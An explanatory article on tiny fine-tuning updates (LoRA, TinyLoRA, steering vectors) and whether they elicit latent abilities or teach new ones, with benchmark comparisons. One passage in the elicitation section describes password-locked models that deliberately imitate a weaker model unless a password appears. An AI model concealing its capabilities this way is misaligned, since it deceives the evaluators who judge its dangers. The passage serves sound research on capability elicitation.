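# Small parameter updates that bring out latent capabilities and behaviors in language models

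## Fine-tuning, low-rank updates and latent capabilities

A language model's weights are the numbers that determine how likely it is to produce one word rather than another. Developers set them in a long first round of training on general text, then adjust them in shorter rounds, called fine-tuning, so that the model follows instructions, works through mathematics or takes on a certain manner. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. Other methods keep nearly all the weights frozen and train only a few numbers. Researchers devised these methods mainly to save memory and storage, but these methods work well enough to raise the question of what fine-tuning does.

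In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 7.6 billion weights, on mathematics problems by adjusting just 13 numbers. Its average score over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1. Training all the weights raises the average to 55.2, so adjusting 13 numbers achieved about two thirds of that gain. The 13 numbers fit in 26 bytes, enough space for four or five short English words. That is too little to hold much mathematics, so most of what the model needed was presumably in its weights already.

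### What training adjusts

A language model's weights stay the same from one question to the next, but its activations, the numbers it computes in turning an input into an output, vary. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a list of activations, often several thousand long, for each token (a word or a piece of one) and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by matrices of weights, and the network adds the result to the layer's input. This running sum is called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the residual stream, so a small change early in the stack can affect all the later layers.

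Pretraining, the long first round of training, uses huge quantities of text and nudges the model's weights so that the token that comes next in the text gets a higher probability. The result is a base model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining but trains on questions paired with example answers. The loss is the sum of the negative log probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of each example answer, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Every token has equal weight, so if the example answer to 17 × 6 opens with "Let's break this down", the model trains on that phrase as well as on the 102.

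Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RL) trains a model on its own answers rather than on examples to copy. A program compares each answer with the known one and returns 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong, and training raises the probability of the tokens in rewarded answers. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples several answers to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. If one answer in four is right, the average is 0.25, so the right answer gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets -0.25. GRPO then rescales these values by the spread of the group's rewards.

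### LoRA and rank

Neither SFT nor RL settles which numbers may move. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the most popular way of restricting them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze each weight matrix W that they wanted to adapt and trained an addition to it:

W' = W + AB

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has d rows but only r columns, and B has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. (Hu and colleagues swap the letters and write the product as BA.) Training starts with A at zero and B filled with random values, so AB is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. If A and B both started at zero, neither would change during training, because the gradient for each contains the other as a factor.

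A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. A rank-1 update to it is the product of a column A and a row B, each with 4,096 numbers, so training adjusts 8,192 numbers, or one for every 2,048 weights. Each further unit of rank adds another 8,192. At rank 2,048, training adjusts as many numbers as the matrix has weights.

A low rank limits the directions in which an update can move a layer's output. A rank-1 update computes a single number from the incoming activations (how strongly they line up with B) and adds that multiple of A to the output. The input determines how far the output moves, but the movement is always along the same line. A rank-2 update allows movement in a plane, and each additional rank adds another dimension. Even a rank-1 update usually changes all 16.8 million weights a little, because the weight in row i and column j changes by the i-th number of A times the j-th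 number of B. The update is small in the sense that all these changes are determined by the relatively few numbers in A and B.

After training, one can add AB to W, and the model runs as fast as it did before. Subtracting AB restores the original weights. Hu and colleagues used rank-4 updates to adapt two of the attention matrices in each layer of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. This shrank the file they had to save for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

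The number of trained parameters grows across a whole model because every matrix needs its own A and B, which must be as long as the sides of the matrix. Morris and colleagues count seven matrices to adapt in each layer of a typical transformer, which makes hundreds in a large model. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, calculates that a rank-1 update to Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, has about 3 million trained parameters. That is less than a twentieth of one percent of the model. It is also the minimum for adapting every matrix this way, since there is no useful rank below 1, and it depends on the model's width and depth, not on the difficulty of the task. Reducing 3 million to 13 requires a different construction, in which the matrices share their trained parameters.

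LoRA does not always match full fine-tuning. In SFT runs by Thinking Machines, low-rank adapters followed the same learning curve as full fine-tuning for a while and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks, apparently because they had reached their capacity. But in RL on mathematics problems, rank-1 LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning.

### Intrinsic dimension and the first small updates

The suspicion that training a few numbers might be enough predates LoRA. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) starts with a toy problem that has 1,000 adjustable numbers. The first hundred must sum to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on through ten groups. These ten conditions leave 990 independent directions in which one can move without spoiling a solution. The problem's intrinsic dimension is 1,000 minus 990, or 10. *Formalizing the Intrinsic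 Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) gives a general definition based on the number of dimensions in the whole space minus the number in the set of solutions.

For a real network nobody can do that subtraction by hand, so Li and colleagues measured it. They froze the starting weights θ₀, drew a random matrix P, and trained only a short list of numbers v, which P spreads over all the weights:

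θ = θ₀ + Pv

Then they lengthened the list until the network reached 90% of the performance that ordinary training gives. A network for reading handwritten digits, with 199,210 weights, needed a list of about 750 entries. This length, the intrinsic dimension, varied by a factor of only 1.33 across 20 such networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 24.

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) took the same measurement on pretrained language models instead of networks that began from random weights, and found that they needed very few trained numbers for their size. RoBERTa-Large, with 355 million weights, needed about 200 to reach 90% of the full fine-tuning result on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. When the researchers pretrained a smaller RoBERTa themselves, the number needed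 for each task fell steadily during pretraining, although pretraining did not include those tasks. Larger models also tended to need fewer numbers than smaller ones. The researchers' interpretation is that pretraining builds a framework in which later tasks have short descriptions.

The 90% mark is easier to reach than it sounds, because it is a share of the final score, not of the improvement. On the same MRPC test, *BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) reports 81.1 for a different model, BERT-Base, with its pretrained weights frozen and 89.0 after full fine-tuning, so the frozen model already reaches 91% of the fully fine-tuned score.

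Their own experiment is harder to discount. They trained only the bias terms, the constants that a layer adds after multiplying by its weights, and the small classifier on top. Bias terms make up 0.09% of BERT-Base. On a standard set of language-understanding tests, the frozen model averaged 62.1, full fine-tuning 82.3, and bias-only training 82.4. Training an equal number of randomly chosen weights reached 78.5, so the choice of parameters mattered, but even a random choice closed about four fifths of the gap between the frozen model and full fine-tuning. On a question-answering dataset, however, full fine-tuning overtook bias-only training as the number of examples grew.

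LoRA appeared in June 2021, the same month as *BitFit*. The work on intrinsic dimension led Hu and colleagues to guess that the change in a weight matrix during fine-tuning would have a low rank. On GPT-3, whose matrices can have a rank as high as 12,288, they found that an update of rank one or two could be enough.

### Elicitation, teaching and pass@k

Ben-Zaken and colleagues saw their result as support for the view that fine-tuning mostly exposes what a model learned in pretraining. Researchers now discuss this as a question of whether fine-tuning elicits, or brings out, a latent capability or teaches the model one it lacked. A latent capability is one that a model shows only after a small intervention, such as a reworded prompt or a brief round of fine-tuning. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) distinguish elicitation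 from teaching by how much information fine-tuning has to add to the weights, and they propose a measure of it in bits.

These definitions are imprecise. "Small" has no natural cutoff, and one round of fine-tuning can both bring out existing capabilities and add new ones. For example, it can teach a model the answer format that a test expects while also adding some skill that the test requires.

A cheap way to look past a model's default behavior is to ask the same question many times. Models pick their tokens partly at random, so the answers differ. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, and they print three sample problems on which a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.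 If those three were the whole test, and each attempt were independent, the scores would come out like this:

| Chance that one attempt is right | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | about 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Pass@k (average) | 36% | 63% | 80% |

The true probabilities are unknown in practice. Chen and colleagues therefore draw n = 200 answers per problem, count the number c that are correct, and work out the chance that k answers picked at random from the 200 include a correct one:

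1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If one of four answers is right and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs contain the right answer, which gives 50%. Estimating the success rate as 1/4 and computing 1 − (3/4)² gives 44%, and Chen and colleagues show that this simpler method is biased.

On the full set of 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Its weights were the same in both cases, so the model could already write correct programs for many problems it usually got wrong, though automatic tests were needed to identify them. A high pass@k can also come from luck when answers are easy to guess. Random guessing on true-or-false questions gives a pass@10 of 99.9%.

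The same arithmetic determines how often RL gets a training signal. If GRPO samples eight answers to the problem with a 0.005 chance of success, all eight will be wrong 96% of the time. Every reward then equals the group average, so the group provides no training signal.

A single score before training is much less informative. Suppose two models each get 2 of 100 multiplication problems right. One never learned to multiply, while the other multiplies well but does not recognize the symbol the test uses for multiplication. The score measures only a model's output under the test's conditions, so it does not distinguish a model that cannot do the computation from one that fails for another reason. Researchers can deliberately create the second kind of failure. The models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains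 a password. Repeated sampling may not reveal the hidden ability, because the model can keep imitating the weaker one.

The difference matters to anyone who judges a model's dangers by its test results, because bringing out a latent ability may take very little data or computing power. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. A high score after training doesn't show whether the ability was already there, since enough training could bring both of the imagined models to the same score. The first model would need more training, because it has to learn multiplication, while the second has to learn only what one symbol means. Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand cut the information it then had to absorb for the target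 task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

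## Training a model to reason by changing thirteen numbers

In February 2026, Morris and colleagues published TinyLoRA, a method that reduced the number of trained parameters from about 3 million in a rank-1 LoRA update to 13. It builds on LoRA-XS, which takes LoRA's columns and rows from the model's own weights and leaves only a very small matrix to train. TinyLoRA shrinks that matrix to a single number, which many parts of the model share.

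### Frozen directions from the model's own weights

Bałazy, Banaei and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-XS*, start from the singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into rank-1 pieces. Each piece has an input direction, an output direction and a strength. Activations that line up with the input direction produce an output along the output direction, in proportion to the strength. LoRA-XS keeps the r strongest pieces of each weight matrix W, freezes their directions and trains only an r by r matrix R that sits between them:

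W' = W + U S R Vᵀ

The columns of V are the r input directions, the columns of U are the r output directions, and S has the r strengths on its diagonal.

With r = 2, R has four entries. If the top left entry is 0.01 and the others are zero, the strongest piece of W becomes 1% stronger. An entry off the diagonal connects the input direction of one piece to the output direction of the other, a link that the original pieces lack. Training can therefore strengthen, weaken, and connect the r strongest pieces, but it can't introduce a direction from outside them.

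At rank r, LoRA-XS trains r² numbers per matrix, however wide the model is. Bałazy and colleagues calculate that a million personalized versions of GPT-3 at rank 16 would take up 144 terabytes with LoRA and 96 gigabytes with LoRA-XS.

Their argument for using W's own directions starts from the total change that unrestricted fine-tuning would make to a matrix. The best rank-r frame for that change would be its strongest singular directions, but nobody knows these before training. The pretrained weights are themselves an accumulation of such changes, so if fine-tuning pushes the weights in roughly the same directions as pretraining did, the singular directions of W are a good substitute.

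That is an assumption about the task, and it holds better for some tasks than for others. In Bałazy and colleagues' tests, W's directions clearly outperformed random ones on tasks close to language modeling. On SST-2, which tests whether a film review is positive or negative, random directions did about as well. W's directions are thus best suited to tasks that resemble what the model did in pretraining.

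### Random matrices and shared numbers

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, each with seven matrices to adapt (four in the attention part and three in the feed-forward part), for a total of 196. LoRA-XS trains 784 numbers in this model at rank 2 and 196 at rank 1, which is its minimum.

TinyLoRA goes lower by building R from fixed random matrices:

R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ

Each P is an r by r matrix of random numbers, drawn once and then frozen, and each of the 196 weight matrices gets its own draw. Training adjusts only v, a list of u numbers. The full update is then

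W' = W + U S (v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ) Vᵀ

This is the technique Li and colleagues used to measure intrinsic dimension, except that TinyLoRA confines the randomness to the small matrix R and takes the matrices around it from the model.

Suppose r = 2, u = 1, and the randomly drawn entries of P₁ are 0.5, −1.2, 0.3 and 0.8. Training changes only v₁, which multiplies all four entries, so their proportions stay fixed. If v₁ is 0.01, the entries of R are 0.005, −0.012, 0.003 and 0.008.

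Several weight matrices can also share one trained number, while each keeps its own random P. Dividing 196 matrices into groups of 16 gives 12.25, so the model needs 13 groups and 13 trained numbers. Stored in bf16, which uses two bytes per number, they take up 26 bytes.

All 196 matrices still change. Using the 26 bytes also requires the original model, the frozen directions and the random matrices. A computer can regenerate the directions and random matrices from the model and a random seed, but this is tricky. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), who ran TinyLoRA independently on ten models in *How Low Can You Go*, save the frozen directions with every adapter so that the adapter works identically on any hardware.

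Morris and colleagues compared designs for small updates, mostly on 3-billion-parameter models. Raising r adds no trained parameters here. Going from 1 to 2 helped a little, but going higher made results worse, and they suspect that the extra frozen directions make v harder to optimize. Results were better when every matrix had its own trained number before any matrix got several. When matrices had to share, grouping neighbors in the stack worked better than grouping matrices of the same type, such as the query matrices of nearby layers. For a given number of bytes, storing a few numbers at 32-bit precision worked better than storing twice as many at 16-bit precision.

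### Scores with 13, 120 and 196 trained parameters

Morris and colleagues trained with GRPO and gave a reward only when the final answer exactly matched the known one. They tried a range of learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and three random seeds. The range matters because a tiny adapter needs much larger steps. Kulkarni and colleagues use a learning rate 100 times higher for a one-number adapter than for LoRA.

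The main test was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version of the model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions:

| Trained parameters | GSM8K after RL | GSM8K after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Training even a single number raised the score to about 82%. The score for 13 numbers is uncertain because Morris and colleagues give 91% in their summary and 94.7% in their discussion of the results. With the same adapter, SFT gained less than half as much as RL, probably because example solutions contain a lot of wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right.

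Training 13 numbers also raised the average score on six tests, some with harder problems, from 40.3 to 50.1. The tests are GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, and two American school competitions, the 2023 AMC and the 2024 AIME. This 9.8-point gain is 66% of the 14.9-point gain from full fine-tuning. Training 196 numbers raises the average to 53.2, a gain 87% as large as that from full fine-tuning.

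A few problems strongly affect the average. AIME has only 30 problems and AMC has 40, but each test counts for a sixth of the total. Judging by the separate test scores in the experiments that supplied the full fine-tuning figures, these two tests account for 55% of the 14.9 points. Solving one more AIME problem raises the six-test average by more than half a point, so solving five or six more would equal the whole difference between training 13 parameters and training 196.

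### Two baselines for one model

Morris and colleagues report that the untrained model scores 76% on GSM8K in one part of their results and 88.2% in their comparison across six tests. Both scores are supposedly for the same weights, but the 12-point difference between them is almost as large as the 15-point gain from training 13 numbers.

The higher figure comes from Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), who applied GRPO with full fine-tuning to ten models in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no instruction training, they report a GSM8K score of 88.2 and a six-test average that rose from 40.3 to 55.2 with training. Morris and colleagues list these numbers under the Instruct version, but Kulkarni and colleagues measured 88.0 for the base version, which supports the original label.

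The shares of 66% and 87% may therefore come from comparing an update to one model with the starting and final scores of another. They are roughly right if Morris and colleagues trained the base version and mislabeled it, but if they trained the Instruct version, the starting score of 40.3 is far too low. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) gives scores for the untrained Instruct version on five of the six tests: 77.1 on MATH-500, 34.9 on Minerva Math, 38.7 on OlympiadBench, 52.8 on AMC and 12.3 on AIME. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 91.6 on the sixth, GSM8K. The six scores average 51.2, slightly more than the 50.1 that Morris and colleagues report after training 13 numbers. The test conditions differ, so the one-point gap is not meaningful, but the gain of about ten points would disappear if they trained the Instruct version.

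Here are the untrained GSM8K scores side by side. "Greedy" means the model always produces its most probable next token, and "sampled" means it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Reported by | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Morris and colleagues | 76 |
| Instruct | *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* | 91.6 |
| Base, greedy | Zeng and colleagues | 88.2 |
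| Base, greedy | Kulkarni and colleagues | 88.0 |
| Base, sampled | Kulkarni and colleagues | 64.9 |

Alibaba's reported score for the Instruct version is 15.6 points above Morris and colleagues' starting point and level with what they reached by training 13 numbers. For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Alibaba reports 86.7% on GSM8K with no further training, while Morris and colleagues averaged 74% after training 100 parameters.

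A capable model can score low for reasons other than mathematical errors. An exact-match check rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form. A model that keeps writing after its answer may hit the length limit, and Zeng and colleagues saw base models do this often early in training. Random sampling lowers the base version's GSM8K score by 23 points in the table above, with no change to the weights. RL rewards any output that passes the check, so it corrects faults like these along with any mathematical errors, and the final score doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of correction.

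In Kulkarni and colleagues' runs, most of the base model's improvement on GSM8K came from giving answers that were already its first choice more consistently. Training four numbers with GRPO raised the model's sampled score by 6.9 points but lowered its greedy score by 1.3. Training 64 numbers raised the sampled score by 15.8 points, to 80.7, and the greedy score by one point. That sampled score is still below the 88.0 that the model gets with greedy decoding before training.

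MATH-500 is a partial exception, because training 64 numbers raised the greedy score from 64.0 to 68.0. Full fine-tuning raised the score of Zeng and colleagues' model from 64.6 to 78.2, so a real improvement was possible, and the small adapter achieved part of it.

Two features of these runs may make tiny adapters look weaker than they are. Kulkarni and colleagues cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, which would hide any benefit from longer reasoning. They also made all 196 matrices share every trained number, the arrangement that did worse in Morris and colleagues' comparisons.

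The Instruct version's gain is harder to dismiss, but the jump from 76% to 91% is still more likely to come from the form of its answers than from better arithmetic. Alibaba had already trained this version with RL. On MATH-500, a much harder test, Kulkarni and colleagues improved it by only 2.9 points even using LoRA with tens of millions of trained parameters, and with tiny adapters they could not distinguish the gains from noise. Morris and colleagues reached 95% with 120 numbers, about three points above Alibaba's figure, and that difference is better evidence of improved mathematics.

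### Finding the numbers by trial and error

With so few numbers to set, Kulkarni and colleagues could use Bayesian optimization, which doesn't need gradients. They chose values for v, ran the model on 256 problems and counted the correct answers. They then fitted a statistical model to all the results so far and used it to choose the next values to try. This technique suits problems with few variables where each measurement takes a lot of time or computation, but it would not work for a search over billions of weights.

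On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B it did better than GRPO, though both worked with the same frozen directions and random matrices. These are the gains in sampled accuracy on MATH-500, from a starting score of 43.5:

| Trained parameters | GRPO | Bayesian optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.8 | +5.8 |
| 2 | +2.2 | +7.1 |
| 4 | +6.9 | +10.3 |

GRPO gained less with two numbers than with one. The search found better settings of the two numbers, so a disappointing result from a tiny adapter can be due to the training method. The search's advantage disappeared at eight numbers on this model, and at 64 and 256 it usually did worse than GRPO.

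### Llama, Mistral and the mathematics models

Morris and colleagues found that Qwen needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama to reach the same score. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters and needed 500, or one kilobyte, to reach 85% on GSM8K. With 100 trained parameters, the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 60% against Qwen's 74%.

The difference is starker for models without instruction training. Kulkarni and colleagues applied GRPO to the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, training up to four numbers that adjust the models' strongest directions. None of the models gained more than 1.9 points on GSM8K or MATH-500. Full fine-tuning produced much larger gains in Zeng and colleagues' experiments, raising Llama-3.1-8B from 39.7 to 79.2 on GSM8K and Mistral-7B from 21.2 to 75.0.

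This may be because Qwen had less to change. Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label how often answers contained habits such as checking a result or going through cases. In Qwen2.5-7B these habits were common from the start and hardly changed during RL. In Llama-3.1-8B they were rare at first and became roughly three to four times as common. Morris and colleagues mention differences in architecture and pretraining, including the chance that Qwen had already seen similar problems.

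A model that is already good at mathematics does not always respond strongly either. Morris and colleagues found that training 196 parameters gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version with extra pretraining on mathematical text, only about 29% of the full gain, compared with 87% for the general model. Kulkarni and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Measured by sampled accuracy on MATH-500, training 256 parameters gave the mathematics model 21.7 of the 30.4 points that LoRA gave it (71%), and the general model 16.9 of 28.5 (59%). Because the ranking reversed in a different setup, the 29% is weak evidence about mathematics models as a class, but it does make the 87% look less typical.

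### Model size and other tasks

Small updates worked better on larger models. Morris and colleagues measured how many parameters they had to train in each Qwen2.5-Instruct model to reach 95% of its performance after full fine-tuning. The number fell as the models grew. They infer that models with trillions of weights may need only a handful of trained parameters for many tasks.

That is a long extrapolation from one family of fairly small models. Part of the trend could come from the starting scores. Alibaba reports that before this training, the Instruct model with half a billion weights scores 49.6 on GSM8K and the 7-billion-weight model scores 91.6, so the larger model may need to improve only slightly to reach 95% of its best score. Small models can also improve more than they do with GRPO. When Kulkarni and colleagues searched over just two numbers for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model scored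 27 points higher on GSM8K with greedy decoding than it did with GRPO, though the standard error was 9 points.

Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, where a program can check every answer, and say the results may not carry over to science or creative writing. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies TinyLoRA to robotics. It trains between a handful and a few hundred numbers to adjust a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot. The target behavior is how high the robot holds an object while carrying it. The model had already been trained on all 130 tasks in the benchmark, so the adapter has to change how the robot performs a movement it can already make.

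## How performance grows with the number of trained parameters

TinyLoRA's scores rise quickly over the first dozen or so trained parameters and then level off. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures the same relationship more crudely, by training a small random subset of parameters and freezing the rest. In the best cases, training 10 to 100 parameters recovered half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. The pattern held across tasks, model sizes and model families, including for reasoning models and when models could use more computing power on each answer.

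### The logistic curve

The researchers found that a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fits the relationship. With the number of parameters on a logarithmic scale, such a curve has the form

R(n) = 1 / (1 + (n₀/n)^s)

Here n is the number of trained parameters and R is the share of the gap that training them recovers. The constant n₀ is the value of n that recovers half the gap, and s sets how steeply the curve rises.

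As an illustration, n₀ = 100 and s = 0.64 roughly match the reported ranges. For n = 1,000, n₀/n is 0.1, and 0.1 to the power of 0.64 is 0.23, so R is 1/1.23, or 81%. If the frozen model scores 40 and the fully fine-tuned model 60, training 1,000 parameters would bring the score to about 56. Other points on the same made-up curve are:

| Trained parameters | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
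| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 81% |
| 10,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 99% |

Going from 50% to 81% takes 900 more parameters, and going from there to 95% takes another 9,000.

An S-shaped curve could come from a model that already had the ability or from one that was learning something new, because R runs from about 0 to about 1 by definition. The number of trained parameters at which the curve rises is more informative, because 100 parameters can store little new knowledge and 10 million can store a lot. But the first part of the gap may close mostly because the model learns the answer format, which Donoway and colleagues expect to happen early. They recommend scoring only the answer itself when measuring what a model can do.

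The reported numbers are upper bounds on how many parameters a task needs, since a better choice of parameters might reach the same performance with fewer.

### Why random parameters can work

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) gives a reason to expect training to fail when the weights are chosen at random. In OLMo-1B, a small open model with about 1.28 billion weights, training 8,192 randomly chosen weights covers on average only 0.00064% of the subspace in which fine-tuning operates.

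However, a tiny overlap doesn't rule out a good solution. In Li and colleagues' toy problem of ten sums, each of 100 numbers, ordinary training that starts with every number at zero gives each number 1% of its group's change. Training only one number from each group still solves the problem exactly, because that number can change 100 times as much. *Neural Thickets* (2026) suggests that something similar happens in language models, where a few directions account for most of the improvement in reward and many different updates move the model along them, so a random selection of updates is likely to include some of these.

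Moving a few weights a long way can make training unstable. According to *Super Weights*, when the only trained weight is one of the model's exceptionally large ones, it produces large activations, which produce a large gradient and therefore a large step, and the next step is larger still. Training the largest weights can therefore be worse than training weights chosen at random.

### One vector per layer

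Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one steering vector for each layer, which is a fixed vector added to the residual stream at the layer's end to change the model's behavior. Unlike a rank-1 LoRA update, a steering vector adds the same amount to every token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 residual stream activations per token, so this method trains 131,072 parameters.

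They trained the vectors with RL and gave a reward when the model put the correct answer in a box. These are the GSM8K scores after training on GSM8K:

| Model | Untrained | Steering vectors | Rank-4 LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |

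The vectors recovered between 88% and 100% of the gap, but some of the untrained scores are too low to be a fair measure of arithmetic. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.1 here, probably because a base model seldom boxes its answers, but 39.7 when Zeng and colleagues measured it. Starting from 39.7, the vectors would have recovered 83% of the gap instead of 92%. This matters for interpreting Llama's poor response to TinyLoRA, because the same base model hardly improved when Kulkarni and colleagues trained up to four numbers, but 131,072 were enough to recover most of the gap.

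Sinii and colleagues also tested the models on MATH, a set of harder problems. Llama-3.1-8B scored 22.8 with vectors trained on GSM8K and 22.1 with vectors trained on MATH itself, so training on the harder problems gave no advantage. It did help with full fine-tuning, where the model scored 16.9 after training on GSM8K and 27.4 after training on MATH. The vectors seem to have brought out general behaviors such as working in steps and boxing the answer, while full fine-tuning seems to have also taught the model something specific to the harder problems.

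Sinii and colleagues conclude that RL amplifies skills the base model already has. They assume that a steering vector can only strengthen existing features. Even if that is true, full fine-tuning may have added something, since the vectors scored five points lower on MATH. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors scored higher than full fine-tuning on MATH, 51.4 to 44.5. The researchers attribute this to the stabilizing effect of training fewer parameters. They also say that they tried only a narrow range of training settings, so full fine-tuning might have done better with others.

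### Training without correct answers

*Label-Free Steering* (Vakada, Li and Ji, 2026) trained similar vectors without using the correct answers. The model answers each problem several times, and the method treats its most common answer as correct. If five of eight attempts give 12, those five get a reward of 1 and the other three get −1, even if the correct answer is 15. GRPO then uses these rewards to adjust one vector in the feed-forward part of each layer. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and vectors of length 3,584, so the method trains 100,352 numbers.

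The model's score on MATH-500 rose from 45.9 to 76.7, but Vakada and colleagues had trained it on those same 500 problems. Their set of 4,500 other problems is a better test, and on it the score rose from 46.3 to 70.9.

This training is close to pure elicitation because it mostly makes a model's common answers more common. A majority vote among the untrained model's answers already scores 73.4 on MATH-500, so 27.5 of the 30.8 points were available without training. The gain is also measured from a low starting score. Kulkarni and colleagues got 64.0 from the same model with greedy decoding, and from that baseline the gain would be closer to 13 points.

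Vakada and colleagues then tested LoRA with the same number of trained parameters, 100,352. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA scored 69.3, compared with 76.7 for the vectors. On LogicVista, a test of reasoning about images, LoRA lowered the score of a vision-language Qwen model from 37.5 to 35.9, while the vectors raised it to 43.4. The two methods scored almost the same with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

To explain such differences, they calculate the part of the full gradient that the trained parameters can follow. They call its squared length the accessible gradient energy. If the gradient over three numbers is (3, 4, 0), training only the first number gives an energy of 9, training only the second gives 16, and training only the third gives 0. For a small enough step, the improvement is at least half the step size times this energy. When they trained one layer's vector at a time, for nine layers,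 the energy varied by orders of magnitude, and its rank correlation with the improvement from training was 0.92.

That guarantee covers one step. In the toy problem with ten groups, a long run can make a lot of progress even when the trained parameters overlap only slightly with the gradient. But when the number of steps is fixed, parameters that capture more of the gradient have an advantage.

### Where rank-1 LoRA falls behind

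Supervised training gives another comparison at equal size. HyperAdapt, which Gurung and Campbell (2025) introduced in *HYPERADAPT*, multiplies every row and every column of a weight matrix by a trained number:

W' = AWB

A and B are diagonal matrices that hold the row and column multipliers, which all start at 1. Together they have as many trained numbers as a rank-1 LoRA update. But the change they make to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can have a rank as high as 4,096, because it adjusts all the directions already in W instead of adding one new direction.

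Gurung and Campbell compared fine-tuning methods on RoBERTa-Large using GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. With about 100,000 trained parameters each, rank-1 LoRA averaged 85.0 and HyperAdapt 86.9. LoRA with 800,000 trained parameters averaged 87.8, and full fine-tuning averaged 88.9.

The deficit of rank-1 LoRA comes entirely from four of the eight tests:

| Test | Rank-1 LoRA | HyperAdapt |
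|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 84.1 | 90.2 |
| MRPC | 85.6 | 89.8 |
| RTE | 77.9 | 80.8 |
| CoLA | 62.0 | 64.9 |
| SST-2 | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| QNLI | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| QQP | 90.2 | 90.3 |
| MNLI | 89.8 | 89.3 |

The first four tasks have the smallest training sets, with a few thousand examples each, while MNLI has almost 400,000. If rank-1 LoRA had lacked capacity, it should have done worst on the large sets. Its MRPC score also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points compared with 0.3 for HyperAdapt. Both facts suggest that rank-1 LoRA is harder to train on little data, rather than too small to represent the solution.

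LoRA can fall behind in RL too. Tian, Li and Wang (2026), in *Growing and Transferring Pathways for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with full fine-tuning on five models and found lower pass@1 on MATH-500 every time:

| Model | Pass@1, LoRA | Pass@1, full | Pass@8, LoRA | Pass@8, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineMath-Llama-3B | 17.7 | 34.7 | 51.0 | 65.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.5 | 10.4 | 25.2 | 19.6 |
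| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 60.8 | 65.1 | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.0 | 67.0 | 85.6 | 88.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.7 | 75.0 | 86.4 | 88.8 |

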